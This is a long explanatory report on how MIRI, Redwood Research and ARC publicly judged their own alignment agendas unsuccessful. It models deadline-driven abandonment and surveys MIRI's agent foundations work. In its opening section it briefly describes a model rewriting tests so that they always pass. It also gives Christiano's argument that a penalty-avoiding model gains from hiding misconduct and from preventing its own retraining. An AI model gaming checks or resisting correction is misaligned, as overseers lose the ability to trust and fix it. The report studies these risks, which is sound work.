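# When alignment research groups declare their own agendas unsuccessful

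## The three groups and what they said

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They let the model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a model can score well without doing what they intended. For example, a programmer who asks a model to make a faulty program pass its tests wants a working program, but the model can also get a high score by rewriting the tests so that they always pass.

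Developers who notice a mistake like this one can usually fix it by changing the training and trying again. Some researchers think this will stop working around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) gives one version of the argument. Penalties for bad behaviour may teach a model to behave well, or they may only teach it to avoid penalties. A model that has learned only to avoid penalties does better if nobody detects its misconduct, and better still if nobody can retrain it. Today's models are too weak to stop developers from retraining them, but a very capable model in wide use might manage it, and developers could then no longer fix the problem. On this view, a solution has to exist before such systems do.

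Even people who work on the problem full time disagree about how likely this is. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Others in the field are far more pessimistic.

A research agenda is a chosen approach to a problem, with its assumptions, intermediate goals and methods. An agenda can fail while the problem stays open. Suppose a laboratory trials a vaccine based on one protein on a parasite's surface, and the vaccinated volunteers fall ill as often as everyone else. That approach seems to have failed, but another laboratory may still succeed with a different protein. And if the first laboratory stored the vaccine badly, the trial did not fairly test even the original protein.

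Between 2020 and 2026, several alignment groups said in public that a line of their own research had failed or disappointed them, or that they had dropped it. In this report, a "verdict" is a statement of this kind. The main examples come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

### The groups

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, a nonprofit, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2013 its main research was agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals and reasoning are. In 2017 it began a second, largely unpublished effort to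 find new foundations for AI that could be aligned (the "2017 directions"). MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and had received $4.38 million from a single funder, Open Philanthropy (MIRI 2020).

Redwood Research does experimental work on neural networks. Its best-known early project, which Daniel Ziegler wrote up, used adversarial training. This means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. Redwood hired contractors to do much of the searching and built software to help them. The researchers wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced fiction in which somebody gets hurt.

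ARC is Christiano's organisation. According to the OpenAI Foundation (2026), which appointed him to its board in September 2026, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed there to the now-standard technique of training models on human feedback. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations. Most of its work is theoretical. It began with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe. It then moved towards heuristic explanations, which are arguments, weaker than proofs, for why a computation behaves as it does. ARC once housed a team called ARC Evals, which tested AI models and later became the independent organisation METR. ARC's verdicts do not apply to that team's work, which was separate.

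The three groups have close ties, so their verdicts may not be independent evidence about the state of the field. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, sits on ARC's board, and in 2021–2022 MIRI helped set up a shared workspace for Redwood and similar organisations.

### Five statements

None of the five main verdicts first appeared in a peer-reviewed paper. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave his in a signed passage of MIRI's December 2020 update. MIRI published its next verdict in a January 2024 strategy update, which its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) condensed into a few lines. Ziegler gave Redwood Research's verdict in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), a blog post that followed the project's formal paper.

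ARC's two statements are easier to miss. The first is half a sentence in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), where Jacob Hilton went through the group's publications in chronological order and explained how each fitted into the overall plan. It appears in his entry on the first publication. The second is a comment that Christiano left in 2026 beneath *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique that a former ARC researcher posted in 2025.

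| Date | Speaker | Object of the verdict | Key words | What the group did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Nate Soares, MIRI | The 2017 directions | "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" | Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to new experiments |
| September 2022 | Daniel Ziegler, Redwood Research | One project: the injury classifier | "produced much less alignment progress than we hoped" | Continued adversarial training on simpler tasks that a computer can check |
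| January 2024 | MIRI, as restated in April 2024 | Humanity's chance of solving alignment in time | "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time" | Put public communication and policy ahead of research |
| October 2024 | Jacob Hilton, ARC | Most of the approaches in ARC's first report on ELK | "most are alternatives that we are no longer pursuing" | Continued with heuristic explanations and, in 2025, chose a narrower goal |
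| 2026 | Paul Christiano, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (comment) | The assumption that some logical facts about a network have no explanation | "We no longer believe that" | Set out to explain everything in purely computational systems |

The five statements in the table differ in kind. Not all are confessions of failure, and only one contains the word "failed".

Soares defined "failed" to mean that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope for the project to give it their main efforts. This was a claim about their own expectations, which they were well placed to make. Soares did not claim to know the cause, but he named poor implementation, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the theory as possibilities. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory.

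His verdict did not cover all of MIRI's research. In the same update, MIRI named two other lines of work as its most interesting public research of 2020. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to model agency. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses under consideration.

MIRI's statement of January 2024 is broader, and is mainly about whether humanity as a whole will solve alignment soon enough. It counts as a verdict on MIRI's own agenda because, as a result, technical research was no longer the institute's top priority. MIRI did not stop such research altogether. Late in 2024, a member of its communications team wrote in reply to the forum user Roko that some alignment research went on, "though much less than before". The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024,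 but MIRI (2024) announced that its members planned to continue their work as independent researchers.

In Redwood's post, Ziegler reported weak results and said the project had fallen well short of its target. But the team did not think it had demonstrated a negative result, because poor choices in the training process could explain what happened. It still regarded adversarial training as one of the most promising ways to align AI in settings where a single failure would be catastrophic. Ziegler also wrote that Redwood's first announcement of the project had been too positive in tone. The team regretted the misleading impression and added a notice to the old post.

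Hilton wrote that ARC had chosen to drop "most" of the approaches in the ELK report. He did not call them failures or say that anyone had refuted them. His wording is consistent with ARC finding fatal flaws in them, finding something it liked better, or being too small to pursue every idea it publishes. Some of the approaches in the report were related to the heuristic explanations that ARC went on to study. ARC also had not dropped the problem itself, since Hilton still described heuristic explanations as a possible route to ELK.

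In a 2026 comment, Christiano gave up a belief rather than a project. ARC had expected to treat certain facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as regularities that a system could learn but nobody could explain. It now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. This makes the agenda harder, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling a fact inexplicable. Christiano presented the change as good news, arguing that bolder claims will let ARC succeed or fail faster.

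ARC's researchers have also postponed work without judging whether it had failed, which an outsider could easily mistake for abandoning it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer described mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposed way to notice when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, as "mostly on the back burner". He added that many of his colleagues remained optimistic about it and that he was not speaking for the whole organisation. In 2024, Hilton had called the method the most promising approach to its part of the problem.

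### What to ask of a verdict

In each of these statements, the kind of failure matters as much as what failed. Redwood said only that its classifier did not work, which is a much smaller claim than saying that adversarial training does not work. A group may mean that its approach could never succeed, that it would take too long, or that its own staff carried it out badly, and anyone thinking of taking up the work again would need to respond differently to each.

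The second question is whether the claim was credible. The people who ran a project know it best and usually dislike admitting disappointment, which are both reasons to take them seriously. But they also chose the project, and they may have tired of it or found something more attractive. It helps if outsiders can check the claim. Redwood published a paper and then further examples of its classifier's mistakes, so readers could judge the results without relying on the team's summary. MIRI kept most of its research private by default and warned that its public work was unrepresentative. Most readers therefore had little more than the word of the people involved when judging the 2017 directions.

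The third question is whether the verdict was well calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out true. For example, about nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely happen. A group can err by abandoning an agenda that would have worked or by staying too long with one that would not. Five statements are far too few to measure calibration properly, and none of the five quoted in the table gives a probability, so a phrase like "sufficient hope" can't be scored against events.

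Christiano did give a figure in *Returning to ARC*, where he estimated about a 10% chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He also saw a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6–12 months if its current bet fails. These forecasts concern an agenda ARC was still pursuing, but they specify what to look for and when. The earlier statements can only be tested more slowly and less exactly, by whether anyone later made the abandoned approach work and whether the groups did better with what they chose instead.

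## Failing by a deadline and failing in principle

An agenda may be unworkable, badly executed or too slow, or a group may drop it because something else looks better. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Four claims

An agenda fails in principle if it would not reach its goal however long anyone pursued it. The best evidence for this is a proof or a counterexample. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof is right, no amount of time, skill or money would have enabled anyone to prove the hypothesis.

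Even a correct refutation may apply only to the agenda as stated. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, asked AI models to prove or refute 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. Some of the counterexamples were trivial cases that the mathematicians may have forgotten to exclude, such as a graph with a single point. A successor should therefore check whether a small repair would save the agenda.

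An execution failure means that the idea never got a fair test because the work or the setup was poor. Evidence for this would be a specific mistake and, ideally, a second attempt that corrects it and does better. Without a second attempt, people can easily blame execution, and their claim is hard to disprove. A successor to the project needs skill most. Money can help by hiring skilled people, but extra years help little if the successor repeats the same mistake.

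An agenda that is too slow might work, but probably not before the result is needed. The claim that an agenda is too slow depends on both the speed of the work and the deadline. A group can support it with a record of how quickly intermediate results arrived, a list of the remaining steps, and a forecast. Soares said he lost hope in the 2017 directions partly because he felt they were "moving too slowly" given MIRI's sense of how far off AGI might be. A successor with a later deadline, or with enough money to speed up the work, could reasonably continue it.

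Slow visible progress does not prove that an agenda fails in principle. A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update argued that conceptual progress often looks minor from outside until a breakthrough arrives, citing Einstein, Newton and Darwin. The commenter also guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop original approaches to alignment.

Finally, a group may leave because something else looks better, in which case much of the evidence for leaving may concern the alternative rather than the agenda. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models people who choose between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality. They grow more pessimistic as the risky option yields nothing, and eventually do best to switch to the safe option for good. Occasionally they switch even though the risky option was better, and this mistake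 becomes more likely as the safe option becomes more rewarding. By the same logic, a research group with an attractive alternative will sometimes abandon a good agenda, and another group that lacks the alternative, or has the resources to pursue both, has less reason to do the same.

### A simple model

A simplified version of the model that Keller and colleagues used shows how much a deadline matters. Suppose an agenda is workable with probability p. If it is workable, success arrives at a constant rate of λ (lambda) a year, so λ = 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. An unworkable agenda never succeeds.

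A workable agenda has a probability of e^(−λt) of producing nothing in t years, while an unworkable one is certain to produce nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the probability that the agenda is workable after t years without success:

p′ = p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

If the group has T years left, its chance of succeeding in that time is:

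p′(1 − e^(−λT))

Take an agenda with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 that has gone three years without success. The probability that it is workable has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.43. Its chance of success is about 0.40 with 30 years left and about 0.17 with 5 years left. A group with 30 years left and no failed years behind it would have a chance of about 0.48. The three failed years lower the chance of success by about 8 percentage points, and having 5 years left instead of 30 lowers it by about another 23.

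This changes if researchers expected the agenda to succeed quickly. The table varies only the rate, with p fixed at 0.5 and the number of failed years at three.

| λ (average wait if workable) | Probability of being workable after 3 failed years | Chance of success, 5 years left | Chance of success, 30 years left | Chance over 30 years with no failed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (100 years) | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
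| 0.1 (10 years) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 (2 years) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 1 (1 year) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With five years left, the agendas at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 have the same chance of success, 0.17. A group might give the same reasons for dropping either one. But the agenda at λ = 0.1 is probably just too slow, and 30 years would more than double its chances. The agenda at λ = 0.5 should have succeeded by now if it was ever going to, so extra time would add almost nothing to its chances.

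Bad execution weakens this inference. Suppose there is an even chance that the group's mistakes ruled out success during those three years. At λ = 0.5, the probability that the agenda is workable is then 0.38 instead of 0.18, because those mistakes may explain the failure even if the idea is sound.

The result also assumes that λ is known and constant. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* instead assumes we know almost nothing about how hard a problem is, and treats each doubling of total effort as equally likely to bring success. Suppose that a workable agenda needs between 0.3 and 300 years of work, with the probability spread evenly over doublings, and that p is again 0.5. A fresh start with 30 years left has a 0.33 chance of success. After three failed years, the chance is 0.21 with 30 years left and 0.09 with 5. The failed years lower the chance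 about as much as the shorter deadline does, because they rule out all the quick solutions. So the claim that the deadline causes most of the drop holds for slow, steady agendas, but not for every agenda.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can't tell whether an approach failed because it was bad or because the whole problem is hard. Each failure therefore lowers the researcher's hopes for every other approach. If alignment agendas share an underlying difficulty, a group that attributes a failure entirely to its old agenda may be too optimistic about its new one.

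### When the forecast changes

A judgment that an agenda will fail by a deadline is no more reliable than the forecast used to set the deadline. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, but one researcher said 52. The agenda in the worked example has a 0.25 chance of success if the deadline is 9 years away and a 0.42 chance if it is 52 years away, so colleagues who agreed about everything in the research could still disagree about whether to continue it.

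Nobody knows the deadline, so a group should average its chance of success over the dates it thinks possible. In the example, an even chance of having 5 years or 30 gives a 0.29 chance of success. Using the average of 17.5 years would give 0.35, which is too high because the extra years in the long scenario raise the chance of success by less than the missing years in the short one lower it.

A group also needs time to use what it finds. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021) models a project in which success after the deadline is worth nothing, and the value of preparatory work depends on how much time remains to build on it. If developers needed 3 years to turn a theoretical result into a working method, a group with 5 years left would have only 2 years to find the result, and its chance of success in the example would fall from 0.17 to 0.08. The same delay would hardly matter to a group with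 30 years left.

People can also move the deadline. MIRI (2024) wrote at the end of 2024 that progress had been "far too slow[...]" to prevent disaster, but its pessimism was conditional on no international effort to suspend frontier AI research. Its newsletter that spring had expressed relatively more hope for a halt long enough to find a realistic way forward. If governments agreed to such a halt, T would grow and MIRI would have reason to reconsider its verdict even without new results in alignment.

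### When research speeds up

A deadline verdict also depends on the speed of research, which AI tools have changed a great deal in mathematics. By April 2026, AI models had solved more than half the problems in First Proof, a set of research questions with unpublished answers, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In September, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, who criticised the AI companies but accepted that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. In December, djbinder (2026) reported in a forum post, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

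Famous successes are a poor guide to the average speed-up, since nobody announces the failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI released in October. These covered about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed to its model, and OpenAI claimed a full solution for only 63% of the 372. Jenne and colleagues' random sample looks more encouraging, as the models offered a proof or counterexample for 125 of the 200 conjectures, typically for a dollar or two per attempt, but only other runs of the models checked the answers. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed these checks, about 60% were standard examples that a specialist would have tried early on.

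λ depends on how much faster whole projects go. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it often does in minutes what would take him hours. Besides finding proofs, he has to come up with theorems, organise the work and understand the result. This is one person's guess, but it shows why a large gain on one task can mean a modest gain overall.

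In the worked example, a 50% speed-up raises the chance of success within five years from 0.17 to 0.22, and a fivefold speed-up raises it to 0.39. No speed-up can raise it above 0.43, the probability that the agenda is workable at all, because faster research doesn't help an agenda that fails in principle.

In *Import AI 478* (2026), Clark describes an example close to alignment. Resolution, an AI safety startup, used AI agents to translate a body of known mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The company believes this lays the groundwork for studying how a model's training relates to its behaviour on new inputs. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. The agents followed a 112-page plan that stayed close to the existing literature, so this is evidence that AI can help researchers write out known theory carefully in less time, but much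 weaker evidence that it can invent new theory.

A conjecture is a precise statement that a proof can establish, but a search for new foundations for AI starts without one, and much of the work is finding it. Physics World notes that posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them. AI tools should therefore help an alignment agenda more if it has already reduced its goal to mathematical questions than if it is still looking for the right questions.

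Checking the results takes time too. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean version did not match the written proof, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution. Still, researchers who plan to rely on a result for safety need to know exactly what was proved.

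AI progress may also bring the deadline closer. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, describes a common argument that models capable of such leaps in mathematics will soon make similar leaps in AI research. He agrees that AGI is probably near, but thinks it is lucky for safety that superhuman research ability came before broad autonomy in the real world. In the model's example, if research becomes 50% faster but the deadline moves from five years to three, the chance of success falls slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The verdicts of 2020 and 2024 need revising to account for changes in both research speed and the deadline, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

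Faster tools make future failures more informative. If the group in the example worked for three more years at the old speed without success, the probability that its agenda is workable would fall from 0.43 to 0.35. At five times the speed, it would fall to 0.14. AI tools can also settle the question by finding a counterexample.

### Two hard cases

Some agendas might need a century. In the model, an agenda with λ = 0.01 has a 2% chance of success with 5 years left, which for most purposes is as bad as being impossible, but a 31% chance with 100 years left. Three failed years lower the probability that the agenda is workable only from 0.50 to 0.49, so a group that gives up at this point has learned very little about whether the idea works. Its verdict depends almost entirely on its deadline and what it believed at the start.

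Such waits have been common in mathematics. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal looked at conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found a half-life of 117 years, meaning about half were still open 117 years after being posed. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.006. This half-life may overstate the wait for ordinary research questions, because harder conjectures are more likely to become famous, and the data end in 2020, before AI tools could contribute much.

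Other agendas can work only with tools that do not yet exist. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky take a similar view of alignment as a whole, believing that people should not attempt it at their current level of cognitive ability and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Until the necessary tool exists, λ is zero, so failure is not evidence against the idea.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how badly the simple model can go wrong. The theorem stood unproved for more than 350 years, and Andrew Wiles had to develop new tools to prove it, as Physics World recounts. With p = 0.5 and a constant λ of 0.01, 350 years of failure would have reduced the probability that a proof was possible to about 3%. That figure is too low because the model treats all those years as fair attempts, when for most of them nobody had the necessary tools.

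Suppose an agenda has p = 0.5, the tool it needs will arrive in ten years, and λ will then be 0.1. With 5 years left, the agenda has no chance. With 30 years left, its chance is 0.43, slightly better than the 0.40 in the worked example. It makes more sense to call this a failure by a deadline than a failure in principle, provided there is good reason to expect the tool. If nobody has any idea how to build the tool, the group should multiply its estimate by the probability that anyone ever builds it.

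### Does the distinction matter?

Someone who takes the deadline seriously could object that it makes no difference why an agenda is unlikely to meet it. If a result is useless after five years, then two agendas with a 0.17 chance of arriving within five years are equally good bets. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, partly because more people will be available to work on the later ones. On this reasoning, a group could go further and leave the slow agendas to its successors.

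The objection is right about the group's own choice if the group's forecast is correct and nobody can move the deadline. But successors, and anyone who expects AGI later than the group did, can only take over the slow agendas if they know which ones were slow. A successor with 30 years has a 0.40 chance of succeeding at λ = 0.1, but only 0.18 at λ = 0.5.

The group itself may need to distinguish failing by a deadline from failing in principle. In Wu's model, a researcher who knows the problem's difficulty never returns to an abandoned approach, but when the difficulty is unknown, the best strategy includes going back. As newer approaches also fail, the researcher comes to suspect that the problem is hard, so the old approach's early failure becomes weaker evidence against that approach. A group that separately estimated whether its agenda was workable, how fast it was progressing and how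 much time it had left, and recorded those estimates, would know which one had to change before it should try again.

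## MIRI: the 2017 research directions and agent foundations

In December 2020, MIRI declared its 2017 research directions a failure. These were an attempt to find new foundations for AI, separate from agent foundations. People sometimes say the verdict was on agent foundations, but MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced cuts only to the 2017 directions.

The mistake appeared in forum discussions of the verdict. One user wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that the institute was still pursuing agent foundations and was scaling back only the 2017 directions. The user then explained that by "agent foundations" they had meant any research into the basic nature of agency. On that definition the mistake is small, because the two lines of work had similar aims. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) says that people who weren't excited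 by MIRI's earlier theories probably wouldn't be excited by the new research either. MIRI's leaders eventually lost hope in agent foundations too, but the institute didn't part with that team until 2024.

### What the 2017 directions were

MIRI's goal was what Soares called "deconfusion", becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but a student today can learn concepts that resolve this. Soares thought AI researchers were still confused about ideas like "optimization", and about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

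Developers usually train a model by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its score. This works even if nobody understands how the finished model reasons. Soares worried that such a model might pursue something other than what its developers had trained it for. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control.

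In its 2017 research directions, MIRI sought new low-level optimization methods that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but be transparent from the outset. They didn't have to be more efficient. MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that could be fully transparent, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI, and planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into software.

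The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor to the work around 2015. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. The need for programming widened the range of people MIRI could usefully hire. Agent foundations had needed an unusual type of mathematician, but Soares believed good engineers could speed up the new research.

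Little else is public. Soares wrote that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon, and he warned that its new optimization algorithms were a long way from picking out pictures of cats.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In November 2018, Soares reported that nobody on the team expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would eventually lead to ways to attack every basic problem in getting an AGI to carry out limited tasks safely.

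A year later he was less satisfied. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2019) quoted him as saying that progress had been slower than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress". He felt less confused every week, since the team might realise, for example, that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed by how long he had spent clearing up his own confusions, though he expected more exciting results "reasonably soon". A year after the post, he wrote that the project had largely failed.

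The lack of results was a better guide to whether the project would work than the feeling of steady progress. Soares had already acknowledged in 2018 that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

The pandemic may also have led MIRI to give up on its 2017 research directions sooner. In 2020, many of its researchers moved to rural areas and lived together in small groups. MIRI found that this shortened its feedback cycles and led to more experiments on the questions that mattered most. It described the move away from the 2017 directions as the biggest resulting change of course. If so, the researchers gave up partly because they had started to test their ideas better.

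The three possible causes that Soares named have different implications. If MIRI had implemented its ideas badly, another group could try them again, but if the underlying theory was flawed, nobody should. If the subject is very hard, other approaches, including agent foundations, are also less likely to succeed. Outsiders can't weigh these possibilities because MIRI kept private the code and failed experiments that would be the best evidence.

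The staff who tried to rescue the project were mainly betting on the first explanation, hoping to find and correct mistakes in how MIRI had done the work. Soares shared some of this hope but thought a rescue would take time away from the search for a better plan. MIRI's leaders had no obvious alternative to switch to, because they remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other groups. They considered hosting a wider mix of projects, committing to an entirely new approach, or using some of the old theory in later plans.

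None of these options produced a replacement. MIRI kept supporting both the 2017 directions and agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In 2022, a MIRI staff member wrote on a forum that the 2017 directions might still offer a tiny amount of hope, but had moved too slowly to offer a significant amount. Saying the work failed to deliver in time is milder than "largely failed" sounds out of context.

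Lack of money does not explain the decision. At the end of 2019, MIRI had a research team of 20, counting one person due to start in February, and planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021. It received roughly $6.4 million in 2020 and spent more than the $6.8 million it had forecast, largely because of the pandemic. After the verdict, it still expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It skipped its usual winter fundraiser, but only because it wanted to have firmer plans to present to donors.

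### The cost of secrecy

MIRI kept its results private by default partly because insights into alignment might also help developers build more powerful AI. Soares used two examples from mathematics to show how hard this is to predict. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. It keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so an alignment insight like this would be safe to share. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, so a similar alignment insight could bring AGI closer.

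Soares also thought that secrecy made research faster. Researchers had told MIRI that they avoided some ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas were dangerous. They could think more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to share nothing. A reader of *On MIRI's new research directions* thought the policy was sensible because people do better work when they focus on very few things.

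MIRI expected the policy to make it substantially harder to recruit, get useful criticism and show donors that the work deserved support. The last of these soon became a problem. In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), MIRI discussed donors who lacked the data to compare it with other places to give.

Abram Demski, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI, later disputed that secrecy had sped up the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. His impression was that this slows it down significantly. He added that people at MIRI had always assumed something would happen if they made a good enough discovery, but it was never clear to him what.

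Secrecy may therefore have helped cause the failure, and it makes the failure harder to learn from. Publishing the details would have been fairly safe if the ideas really were a dead end, and it could have stopped others from repeating them. But Soares still had some hope for the theory, so the original argument for keeping it private still applied.

### What agent foundations achieved

MIRI published much more about agent foundations, so outsiders can judge that work. Most of it concerns a gap between mathematical models of agents and real agents. In the usual model, the agent is like a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but can't be changed by anything in the game. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it acts on.

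MIRI calls the resulting problems embedded agency. There may be no sharp boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world. It has to reason about itself, such as when deciding whether to rewrite its own code. Its parts may also work against each other.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. Under it, anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic should already be certain whether a given 500-digit number is prime, since the rules settle the question. In practice, it's reasonable to be unsure until someone does the calculation. In 2016, MIRI researchers published logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities in such cases.

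Logical induction is based on an imaginary market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and its price, between 0 and 1, serves as the statement's probability. Every day the market sets new prices, and a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders look for mistakes in the prices, using any strategy a computer can run reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with what the process has proved so far. A logical inductor is a set of daily prices that no such trader can exploit.

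The main theorem is that a computer can calculate prices like this. Several useful properties follow. Prices settle down over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. The market also learns patterns before it sees the proofs. Suppose that a fast program lists statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, all of which are provable. If Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth statement on day n, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

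even if the proof of each statement arrives long after day n.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm behind the proof is far too slow to use. Soares valued the result because MIRI could now write down a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts, which nobody there had been able to do a few years earlier.

**Cartesian frames.** Scott Garrabrant's framework drops the assumption that the world comes already divided into an agent and an environment. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a rule that says which world results from each combination. Take a person who controls the heating in a room but not the window:

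| | Window closed | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on | Warm | Mild |
| Heating off | Cool | Cold |

If we redraw the boundary and count the window as part of what the person controls, the same four outcomes fit in a table with four rows and one column. Garrabrant used frames like these to define when one agent is part of another and to study the order in which choices happen. That order matters if, for example, an agent can act on a prediction of its own decision.

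**Infra-Bayesianism.** A standard Bayesian reasoner begins with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for everything it might observe. Many of the theory's guarantees fail if the truth is not on the list, which is almost inevitable when the world is much bigger than the reasoner. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel let a hypothesis be a whole set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In the simplest version, the agent chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

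maximise over π the minimum, over all distributions μ in the set, of E(U | π, μ)

Here E(U | π, μ) is the average value of the outcome if the agent follows π and μ is correct. Suppose one bet pays 10 with probability exactly 0.5, and another pays 12 with probability between 0.3 and 0.8. The first is worth 5 on average, while the second could be worth as little as 3.6, so the agent takes the first. In 2020, MIRI was interested in the framework mainly because it seemed to apply to so many problems, including embedded agency and decision theory.

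These results are real progress on the questions MIRI asked, but it is much less clear whether they are progress towards safe AI. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, and said they weren't meant to. But he also hoped that MIRI could clear up enough confusion, and pass the results on to AI developers, before anyone built AGI. A theory that never reaches those developers meets only part of that goal.

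Outsiders had doubts from early on. In 2017, a researcher considering how much Open Philanthropy should support this sort of theory thought well of MIRI's staff but tentatively put the chance that the theory would prove applicable at 25%. Some people who favour theory were also critical. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that much of MIRI's research wrongly treated formal proof as a model of reasoning in general, whereas people mostly reason by experimenting, building models of what they find, and using those models to decide what to do. Demski had already moved in a similar direction around December 2018, when he turned from classical decision theory towards theories of learning, which Kosoy was also working on.

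*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, may be the MIRI work with the clearest link to modern AI. It is about when training might produce a model that pursues a goal of its own, and what happens if that goal differs from the one the developers intended. The paper helped shape MIRI's account of embedded agency, and MIRI was extremely happy with the research it prompted elsewhere.

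### Pessimism about the whole field

In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked incredibly grim and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In April 2022 he published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He argued that humanity would probably not survive AGI, and that people should work to improve the odds, however slightly, instead of acting on comforting assumptions.

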